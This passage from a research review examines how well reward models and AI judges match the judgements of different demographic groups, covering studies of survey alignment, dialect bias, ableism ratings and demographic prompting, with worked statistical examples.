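Removing differences in speed also removes information about who cares more. In the example of the 80% and the 20%, the minority is faster because its preference is stronger, and ResponseRank would treat that speed as a personal habit. Echenique and colleagues' method instead assumes that any difference in speed reflects preference. Response times can't show which assumption is right without repeated judgements or other knowledge of the raters.

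ResponseRank doesn't prevent every error about slow raters either. A second-language reader may take longer on one pair than another because the answers are longer, regardless of how strong each preference is. When Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from MultiPref, the dataset in which four raters judged each pair, they allowed for this by comparing only pairs of similar length, but the times still didn't improve the reward model. They suggest that the recorded times included the time raters spent stating how strong their preferences were and giving reasons.

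Agreement between raters worked better as a measure of preference strength. The reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, when MultiPref's pairs were ranked by how many of the four raters agreed. But agreement measures how widely people share a preference rather than how strongly they hold it. In the admissions example, this method would treat essay tips as clearly better than information about the Pell Grant, no matter how much the low-income students need it.

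## Whose judgements do these systems match by default?

When given no information about the rater, reward models and AI judges match some people's judgements better than others'. Researchers have tested this with opinion surveys, lists of concepts, texts in different dialects and ratings of offensive comments.

These tests measure two kinds of error. A system misjudges a rater if it predicts a rating that the rater wouldn't give. It misjudges a writer if it scores a text wrongly because of the writer's dialect or circumstances. A system could predict every rater perfectly and still misjudge writers if the raters looked down on a dialect.

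### Reading opinions off a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open-source reward models. The model receives a question, the list of possible answers and one of those answers, and returns a score. Once every answer has a score r, a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$P(\text{answer } c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

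With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. One survey question is how likely robots or computers are to do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The scores and the group's answers in this table are invented.

| Answer | Score | Reward model's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 2 | 64% | 10% |
| Probably | 1 | 24% | 20% |
| Probably not | 0 | 9% | 40% |
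| Definitely not | −1 | 3% | 30% |

Elle then measures the distance between the two sets of shares. When the answers have a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps along the scale that responses would have to move to turn one set into the other. Here it is 1.39 steps out of a possible 3. Alignment is 1 minus the distance divided by its maximum, which gives 0.54. Elle averages alignment over all questions. For answers without a natural order, Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead.

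The human answers came from OpinionQA and PRISM, the dataset of feedback on many language models. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with respondents sorted into 60 groups by characteristics such as age, income, religion and party. PRISM also provided 60 groups. Elle ran the reward models in 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Which groups the scores match

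Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are closer to people's. Dividing all the scores in the table by ten makes the shares nearly equal and raises alignment from 0.54 to 0.83, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

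Elle therefore focuses on which groups each model matches best and worst. On OpinionQA, the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). The orders were most similar for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80). They were much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

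The best-matched respondents were Southerners and people with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, as did those who named a party outside the main options. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked worst. Elle reports that the differences in rank are statistically significant, but gives the same test statistic, 295.7, for both surveys, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

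Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the last group may be matched almost as well as the first. The measure also favours groups whose members disagree with each other. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.97 with a group that split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Its alignment would be only 0.53 with a group in which 90% answered "definitely" and 10% "probably", or with a group equally united at the other end of the scale. People with strong political views may rank low partly because they agree with each other more, even if the reward models don't favour moderate opinions.

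The survey respondents also stated their own opinions rather than rating a chatbot's answers. Someone who is sure that a robot will take her job may still prefer an answer that sets out both possibilities. Elle's results are therefore only indirect evidence about misjudged raters.

Elle also tested the reward models for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Some models tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, while others tended to prefer the answer that nobody can know. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. These errors affect the people described in a text, who may not be its raters or writers.

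### Describing the group to the reward model

Elle then put a description of a group before each question to see whether the scores would move towards that group's answers. The description was a short first-person statement, an instruction to answer as a member of the group would, or a question about the characteristic that defines the group, followed by its answer.

The effect sizes were small, at 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06 for the three methods. All were highly significant, but with enough comparisons even a tiny effect will be. Most of the models matched the groups better without the description. On a test of stereotypes, adding a description made two of five models more likely to prefer stereotyped text and one less likely, and barely changed the other two.

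Unlike Pitis and colleagues, whose reward model did make good use of such descriptions, Elle hadn't trained the models to use context.

### Scores for single concepts

The seven models in Elle's study were fairly consistent in which groups they matched, but reward models can differ a great deal in what they score highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open-source reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 answers. One model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and another from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom".

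The researchers compared the reward models' scores with people's judgements on EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. The researchers ranked the same items by the score each reward model gave them as the greatest thing, person or concept.

The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the volunteers and a reward model, and 0.55 between two reward models. This means the volunteers and a typical model would put two random items in the same order roughly 65% of the time, and two models would do so roughly 78% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

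Some of the largest gaps involved sex and social groups. The volunteers ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the models ranked it 6,591 on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups often appear in offensive answers that raters reject, so reward models learn to give the names themselves low scores. They also found that reward models built on the same language model had more similar rankings, even after accounting for performance on a standard test. Some default preferences may therefore come from the original language model rather than from the raters.

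The volunteers weren't a representative sample. They also saw pictures and could ask for more context. The website combines their choices into a single ranking, so the comparison can't show which volunteers the reward models misjudge. A low score for "Black people" is a judgement about a mention of the group, and it doesn't show how well the model predicts Black raters' preferences.

### When the writer uses a different dialect

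In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models misjudge people who write in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 pairs of answers with known preferences and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. They then checked how often 17 reward models gave the preferred answer the higher score.

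Average accuracy fell from 78% on the original texts to 74% on the translations. Every model did worse, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in the original, but in the translation it scored an answer that gave the PIN higher.

The researchers kept the original preferences, assuming that translating a pair doesn't change which answer is better. No speakers of African American Language compared the translated answers, so the study doesn't measure whether reward models mispredict their judgements.

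Translation by rule can also produce odd sentences. In an earlier test of part of the method, speakers rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might therefore penalise a text for being clumsy rather than for its dialect.

Results were more mixed for texts written by people. Mire and colleagues used 17 reward models to score 2,365 texts in African American Language and versions that people had written in mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. With the rule-based translations, all 17 had scored mainstream English higher. However, the human-written texts had no prompts, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts.

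### How disabled people and AI judges rate ableism

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared AI ratings of hostile comments with ratings by the people such comments target. The study used 175 ableist comments, which demean disabled people, and 25 comments that weren't ableist. Four language models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated the comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. The table gives average ratings.

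| Who rated | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

This study measures how AI judges misjudge raters, at least as a group. When rating toxicity, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude were closer on average to non-disabled people. When rating ableism, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were closer to disabled people, and Claude rated the comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. So which group an AI judge matches can depend on whether it is asked to rate toxicity or ableism.

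Average ratings can also be similar even when ratings of individual comments differ widely. Disabled participants rated the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity on average, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Across the ableist comments, language models' toxicity ratings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with disabled people's ratings. Part of the mismatch is probably due to chance, since only a handful of people rated each comment.

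In the study, Claude also misjudged a commenter who explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism and Claude rated it 6.6, so a moderation system that relied on Claude might have removed a comment against ableism.

The researchers gave definitions of toxicity and ableism to the participants but not to the language models. A later audit of Western and Indian language models, *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), asked people to rate ableism from 1 to 10 but told the models to use 0 to 10. Unless researchers adjust for this, a person and a model that both give a comment the lowest rating will appear to differ by a point.

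### When the judge doesn't know who is asking

An AI judge may need to know about the person who will use an answer as well as the person whose rating it is predicting. For example, advice to try fasting may be safe for most people but dangerous for someone with diabetes. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user whose profile it received. Health and finance professionals wrote the profiles to represent people of low, medium and high vulnerability.

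Without a profile, o3 rated the answers at about 5, or safe. With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, its ratings of the same answers fell to about 3, or somewhat unsafe. With a medium-vulnerability profile, the ratings fell to about 4 for answers about health and barely changed for those about money. With a low-vulnerability profile, they stayed at 5 or rose towards 6, which suggests that o3 didn't lower its ratings just because it was given a profile.

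In practice, users might mention the relevant facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the user's question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another used the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without a profile.

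The study shows that o3's safety rating depends heavily on whether it is given the user's circumstances. It doesn't directly measure misjudged raters or writers, because no person rated the safety of the answers. Checking whether 3 is the right rating for a vulnerable user would require expert judgements, which the researchers describe as difficult to obtain.

### Evidence that errors don't depend on the group

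If AI judges match some groups better by default, their error rates should differ between groups. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, looked for such differences in datasets on irony, sarcasm and hate speech. They drew 1,000 individual ratings from each and had one language model, gpt-oss-120b, predict them with three prompts. One gave only the task, one added examples, and one described the rater's demographic profile. They then ran 21 tests of whether error rates differed by gender, age, ethnicity, nationality or, for hate speech, whether the rater was a Muslim immigrant to the UK.

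Two of the 21 had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that differences this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the true error rates were equal. But with 21 tests, we should expect about one such result by chance alone. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{21} \approx 66\%$$

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by 21 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.002. No result met this threshold. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but also makes real differences harder to detect, especially in small groups.

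The largest gap was in the sarcasm data, where the prompt with examples gave these error rates. The ranges in the last column are approximate and treat every rating as independent.

| Raters' ethnicity | Ratings | Error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 117 | 0.38 | 0.29–0.47 |
| White | 746 | 0.28 | 0.25–0.31 |
| Asian | 70 | 0.30 | 0.19–0.41 |
| Mixed | 43 | 0.23 | 0.10–0.36 |

The test across all four groups gave a p-value of 0.161, so differences like these could easily arise by chance. Comparing only Black and White raters would give roughly 0.03, but choosing that comparison after seeing which group stands out would exaggerate the evidence.

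These figures also don't show that the error rates are equal. If the true rates were 0.38 for Black raters and 0.28 for White raters, even a direct comparison of 117 ratings from Black raters with 746 from White raters would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in five. The researchers would need about 600 ratings from Black raters to raise that to four in five.

Similar error rates can also hide a difference in how well a system represents two groups. In the hate-speech data, one group labelled 5% of tweets as hateful and the other 21%, a highly significant difference. The prompt with examples gave error rates of 15% and 17% for these groups. But that prompt doesn't mention the rater, so the language model flags about the same share of tweets for both groups, which must be too many for one or too few for the other.

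In Mehrotra and colleagues' main experiments, AI judges did predict one group badly, raters aged 50 and over. When GPT-5.2 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments without examples or a profile, its estimate for this group was off by 28 percentage points, compared with 14 for raters aged 18 to 34. For the politeness of emails, the errors were 11 and 4 points. Chance could explain the 11-point error, because the politeness sample seems to have included only about 46 ratings from people aged 50 and over, but the offensiveness sample had about 108, too many for chance to explain a 28-point error. Yet in the sarcasm data, where gpt-oss-120b made the predictions, raters aged 50 and over had the lowest error rate of the three age groups, at 0.24 compared with 0.30 and 0.31.

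## Does telling an AI judge the rater's group help?

Developers could try to correct an AI judge's default match with demographic prompting: telling the judge the rater's gender, race, age or education and asking it to judge as such a person would. Two studies seem to conflict on whether this works. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that it often moved AI judges' judgements further from those of the group named in the prompt. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI estimate of a group's average judgement can be as accurate as the average of several members' own ratings.

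### Comparing spreads of ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight language models rate the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The models used the same five-point scales on which 971 people had already rated the 7,210 texts. Each model rated the texts with no rater profile, with one attribute (such as "woman") and with two. The researchers treated the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings as its prediction of the spread of a group's ratings.

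To compare a prediction with a group's actual ratings, they used the earth mover's distance, the same measure that Elle used for survey answers with a natural order. It is the average number of steps that ratings would have to move to turn one spread into the other. With p for the model's shares and q for the group's, the distance and the similarity score s are

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j - \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \right| \qquad\qquad s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

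The score is 1 when the model's predicted distribution of ratings is identical to the group's, and 0 when the model puts all its probability at one end of the scale and all the group's ratings are at the other.

Four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that attacked male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Llama 3.1 70B was told that the rater was a woman and then predicted their ratings.

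| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model's prediction | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Women's running total | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Model's running total | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between totals | 34% | 47% | 24% | 25% | 0% |

The gaps add up to 1.30 steps, so the score is 1 − 1.30/4, or about 0.67. Without the profile, the model's probabilities give a score of 0.64, so the profile brought the model's predictions slightly closer to the women's ratings.

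Comparing averages would lead to the opposite conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the women's average rating was 0.375, while the model's was 0.62 without the profile and 0.05 with it, so the profile made the error larger. But averages can hide disagreement between raters. Four men who rated the same comment also averaged 0.375, but their reactions were all mild (2 or 3 on the original scale), whereas the women's were divided.

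When only one member of a group has rated a text, the similarity score can also favour a less accurate prediction of the group's spread. Each text had about six ratings, and often only one from a Black or Asian rater. Suppose a quarter of a group would choose 2, half would choose 3 and a quarter would choose 4. If one member rates each text, a model that predicts this spread exactly will average 0.81, while a model that predicts that everyone will choose 3 will average 0.88. For the smaller groups, the study therefore comes closer to testing predictions of one person's rating than of a spread.

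### The default match depends on the task

Without a profile, the models matched White raters better than Black raters, on average over the three tasks. The gap was 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. The larger gap is about a third of a step on the five-point scale. Every model also matched college-educated raters best, and none matched men noticeably better or worse than women.

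These gaps are partly an artefact of the number of raters. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank a lot and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of these models still matched White raters better than Black raters.

The pattern was weaker for offensiveness alone. Three of the 12 instruction-tuned models did not match White raters better than Black raters, and nine of the 12 matched people without a college education best. The reward models in Elle's study also matched less-educated respondents best, so the closer match to White and college-educated raters is an average over particular tasks and does not hold for every AI overseer.

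### Which groups the profiles helped

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, but the average gain was only 0.014, or about a twentieth of a step. Base models spread their probability widely across the ratings, so a profile might have improved the match just by reshaping an almost flat prediction. To check, the researchers counted how often a model's most probable rating was also the group's most common one. Profiles raised that share for base models too, by 3.2 percentage points.

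For the 12 instruction-tuned models, the average effect of profiles was close to zero. Profiles helped five models, hurt five and left two unchanged. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

The effect of profiles averaged near zero but differed between groups. Profiles moved instruction-tuned models closer to White raters, men and people without a college education, and further from women and Asian raters. The largest loss was for Black raters, at 0.033. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters (about 0.3 of a step) and 0.087 for Black women. Black raters had a smaller loss on intimacy (0.018) and none on politeness.

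Occhipinti and colleagues say that adding a profile improves the match with majority groups and worsens it with minority ones, but the match also worsened for people with graduate degrees and improved for people without a college education. The gains also held up less well than the losses when the researchers changed the prompt. In the second version, they wrote the profile as the model's own reply to an interviewer, with statements such as "I am White". Instruction-tuned models then matched all 16 groups worse with a profile than without one, while base models still matched all 16 better. The loss for Black raters grew by 0.008.

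### Exaggerated and invented differences

To find out why profiles hurt, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating differs from the average of all raters with how far the group's profile shifts a model's average rating. These are the figures for offensiveness and instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
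|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but models told that a rater was Black exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model that the rater was a woman made it rate the comments as more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles activate stereotypes about who takes offence.

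The real differences in the table are measured from the average of all raters, but the shifts are measured from the model's default, which may already lean towards one group. A model whose default was close to White raters' judgements would need a larger shift to reach Black raters' judgements. Comparing two profiles with each other avoids this problem, and the conclusion about offensiveness still holds. Black and White raters' ratings differed by 0.070, and the two profiles' ratings differed by 0.106, so the model again exaggerated the difference by about 50%. Women's ratings were 0.003 below men's, but the woman profile produced ratings 0.043 above those from the man profile.

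The same comparison gives less evidence of stereotyping on the other tasks. On intimacy, the gap between the profiles (0.047) was close to the gap between Black and White raters (0.043), but the match with Black raters still got worse. On politeness, Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters, but the AI judge gave lower ratings with the Black profile than with the White one.

Much of the effect seems to come from profiles shifting a model's ratings in ways that have little to do with the group. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse they matched the group's, with a correlation of −0.93. On politeness, models had rated the emails too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles tended to raise those ratings and so improved the match, but only five of 11 profiles shifted them in the direction in which the group actually differed. A profile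 can therefore improve a model's score for a group without helping the model represent what is particular to that group.

Other studies have found that models understate the differences between groups rather than exaggerate them. According to *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers to opinion surveys by less than 2% of their error, and racial attributes had the weakest effect. An answer that was off by 10 points would typically move by less than 0.2 points. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often made very similar predictions for groups that gave very different answers. Elle's descriptions of groups also had only small effects on reward models.

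These findings are compatible with stereotyping, since a model can ignore most real differences and exaggerate a few familiar ones. It can also understate disagreement within a group. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes earlier research in which models given a demographic identity treated that group as uniform and often repeated outsiders' views of it. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), models reproduced only 11% of the spread in Nigerians' survey answers, compared with 70% to 87% for rich Western democracies.

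### Studies in which profiles helped

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the demographic attributes in five datasets on five open models. It measured agreement with individual raters by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Four of the five models predicted toxicity ratings best when given one to three attributes. The largest gain came from telling Mistral-7B the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ, which raised kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. For politeness ratings, four models predicted best without any attributes, and adding race lowered one model's kappa from 0.244 to 0.101.

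Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that a few attributes help and a full profile hurts. But the toxicity data had eight attributes, which can form 255 combinations. Even if all the differences were random, the best combination would usually beat having no profile, and it would probably not be the one with all eight attributes. There is better evidence that a full profile hurts, because it made most models significantly worse on toxicity.

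A proposed explanation for why some attributes help more than others is that a profile can work when the groups it separates react to the same words in similar ways. When the groups react in opposite ways, an attribute can strongly affect ratings and still be of little use in a prompt. How much an attribute affected human ratings didn't predict whether it would help a model.

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) challenge Occhipinti and colleagues more directly in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*. They asked versions of Llama and Qwen whether social media posts were offensive. Naming the rater's race and gender usually improved accuracy, but it made predictions worse for Hispanic women and barely helped for Black women. Describing values inferred from 14 of a group's earlier judgements generally worked better than naming the group.

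Models answered "not offensive" more often when given a profile, and this general shift may also explain some of these gains. The definition in the prompt covered posts that could be offensive "to anyone", which invites a model to call too many posts offensive. Answering "not offensive" more often would therefore improve predictions for most groups, but it would hurt them for Hispanic women, who called 65% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group. The shift can't explain all the gains, because predictions also improved for White men, who had the next-highest share at 57%.

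### When one AI estimate equals several raters

Amin and colleagues asked AI models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic, rather than to answer as a member of one of those groups. For each of 120 comments, they compared these estimates with the actual percentages among about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people who had rated it. Other people had estimated the same percentages without seeing those ratings.

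For all three groups, a single estimate from each of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's estimate. For women, a single GPT estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

It may seem odd that an AI estimate could beat a group member's honest opinion. But one rating is a poor estimate of an average. If 60% of a group call a comment toxic, each person's rating is either 1 or 0, and its average squared distance from 0.6 is

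$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

Averaging k randomly chosen members reduces this to 0.24/k. An AI estimate usually changes little when someone repeats the question, but it may be consistently too high or too low. Amin and colleagues describe both kinds of estimate with one formula. With bias μ (the average error), variance V (how much estimates scatter around their own average) and correlation γ (how far different estimates err together), the expected squared error of k averaged estimates is

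$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Only the last of the three terms shrinks as k grows. This table applies the formula to the example, with invented figures for the AI.

| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Squared error | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group member's rating | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Average of five members | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 5 |
| AI with moderate bias | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
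| AI with large bias | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.4 |

Matching five raters is a modest standard, because a squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of 22 percentage points. The AI's advantage also depends on the group being divided. If 95% of the group call a comment toxic, one member's rating has a squared error of only 0.0475, so the moderately biased AI is no better than a single member.

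Collecting more AI estimates helps little. Repeating the question can't reduce the moderately biased AI's error below 0.04, the square of its bias. Averaging different models helped modestly, but the mixture was often still worse than the best single model. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) similarly reports that averaging several AI judges added little, while averaging more people added a lot. This was despite GPT-5's ratings following the group's average more closely than those of 29 out of 36 people did.

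People who estimate a group's opinion also have biases, and those biases can reinforce each other. Suppose a man estimates the share of women who would find a comment toxic. If he knows few women who object to such comments, he may guess 0.1 too low. If he also judges partly by his own higher tolerance, he may lower the guess by another 0.1. His total bias is then 0.2, and its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 that comes from squaring the two errors separately and adding them.

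Amin and colleagues suggest that the two causes of error reinforce each other more often when people judge a group they don't belong to, and that this is less likely with AI errors. They found that people made larger errors when estimating another gender's judgements, especially when women estimated men's, while the AI's errors were more stable. But they measured only the total error, so their results can't show that the two causes reinforced each other.

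### Narrow groups

Amin and colleagues expected AI estimates to be worse for groups that appear less often in training data. They tested 16 models on chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. All 16 made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White ones.

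Part of the increase may arise because narrower groups have fewer raters, which makes their recorded averages less reliable and an equally good AI estimate seem further off. If the true share is 60%, chance adds 0.0024 to the squared error on average with 100 raters, and 0.024 with 10. Sampling error can't explain all the results, because several models became more accurate when the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. Narrowness alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model represents a group.

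### How reasoning can change the question

Letting a model reason before answering often made its estimates worse. For example, one comment said that men are trash, and 89% of non-binary raters called it toxic. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned that the insult was aimed at men, not non-binary people, and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic.

Amin and colleagues call this "criterion drift". The model was supposed to predict how many people would object to a comment, but it applied a definition of toxicity instead. In the models they examined, the drift tended to lower the estimates. That helped a smaller Qwen3 model, whose average estimate had been 79% when the true figure was 63%, but hurt the larger one, which had averaged 61%.

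Atil and colleagues also found that reasoning improved smaller models' toxicity predictions and made larger models' worse, although the prompt in this comparison didn't name a group. But in Ghate and colleagues' test with long user profiles, reasoning helped one model find the relevant statement. Reasoning may be more useful for applying information about a person than for guessing a percentage that can't be deduced.

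### Can the models tell groups apart?

A model can have a low error without using the group's name. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men call one comment toxic, and the figures are reversed for the next comment. A model that answers 55% every time has a squared error of 0.0025, which is what you would expect from averaging the ratings of almost 100 randomly chosen group members, but its answers don't show how women and men differ.

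Amin and colleagues therefore subtracted one group's figure from the other's for each comment, and checked how well the estimated differences correlated with the real ones. A correlation of 0 means that the estimates are no help in telling which comments divide the groups, and 1 means that they follow the real differences perfectly.

| Source of estimates | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
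|---|---|---|
| People estimating their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

For women and men, the best AI result was 0.34, from GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort, and none of the differences between people and AI models was statistically significant. For men and non-binary people, human estimates were significantly better than those of several models, though GPT-5.1 with low or medium effort did about as well as people.

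This is the clearest sign of a remaining human advantage, but the evidence is weak. Amin and colleagues tested 19 models and report p-values between 0.02 and 0.03 for that comparison. None of these p-values would pass a correction for 19 tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. Even the best correlations are low, partly because the measured differences contain a lot of chance variation.

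Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues say this is because the two groups largely agreed, citing a standard deviation of 0.032 in the differences. But with only about 15 non-binary raters per comment, chance should produce a standard deviation nearer 0.1. The 0.032 may be a variance, which would mean a standard deviation of about 0.18 and much less agreement than they suggest.

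### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the same model with and without a profile, while Amin and colleagues compared AI estimates with human estimates and ratings. Only the first comparison directly tests whether telling an AI judge the rater's group helps, because a judge could outperform one human rater and still do better without the profile.

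The studies also differed in whether the model had to predict a group's full spread of ratings or its average. On a five-point scale, a model can get the average right and the spread wrong. But Amin and colleagues reduced each rating to toxic or not toxic, so the average determines the spread. If 60% of ratings are toxic, 40% are not. The way the model was asked may matter more. A model told to answer as a Black woman has to give one person's rating, while a model asked for a percentage can take disagreement into account. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models described a group's spread of opinions better than they reproduced it by answering as members of the group.

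Differences in task and model explain less, because judging whether a comment is toxic is similar to judging how offensive it is, and both studies used models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. Both studies also found a similar effect of instruction tuning. In Amin and colleagues' study, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average bias of 0.009 as a base model and 0.098 after instruction tuning, while its variance fell from 0.033 to 0.001. The tuned model's judgements varied less but leaned more in one direction, much like those of the instruction-tuned models in the other study, whose offensiveness ratings rose when they were given profiles. The base model's low average bias doesn't mean it judged each comment accurately, because overestimates for some comments cancel underestimates for others.

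Group size explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Amin and colleagues' strongest results concern women and men, and both studies found AI judgements further from those of Black raters. The results for women are still unresolved. Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming women in the prompt made offensiveness predictions worse, while Amin and colleagues found that AI estimated women's toxicity judgements better than individual people did. Testing both kinds of prompt on the same comments, with and without the group's name, would show whether the wording of the question explains the difference.

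A developer who has some ratings from a group can use them to correct the AI's estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate all their texts, measured its average error on the texts that people had also rated, and used that error to correct the overall estimate. Telling GPT-5.2 the raters' demographic group had not reduced its 28-point error on offensiveness for people aged 50 and over. With about 22 human ratings from that group, the corrected estimate was off by less than 6 points. When the researchers collected slightly more ratings from groups that GPT-5.2 predicted badly, the error for people aged 50 and over fell a little further, but the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points.

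Correcting an AI judge's prediction of a group's average judgement doesn't identify the members who differ from that average. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research showing that a rater's own past judgements predict their next judgement better than demographic labels do.

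## How well can one rater be predicted from their own record?

A system's predictions about a rater are often wrong even when it has that person's earlier judgements. In a 2026 test with three possible answers, the best system was right less than 60% of the time, and the raters who disagreed most with others were among the hardest to predict.

### Describing raters by their survey answers

An early attempt to predict individuals' ratings used what raters said about themselves. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) trained a small language model on comments that people had rated from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated about 20 comments.

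The model could also receive a description of the rater. The demographic part included race, gender, education and politics. The survey part included which kinds of website the rater used, whether anyone had targeted them with toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
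|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and rater ID | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All of the above, with rater ID | 0.74 |

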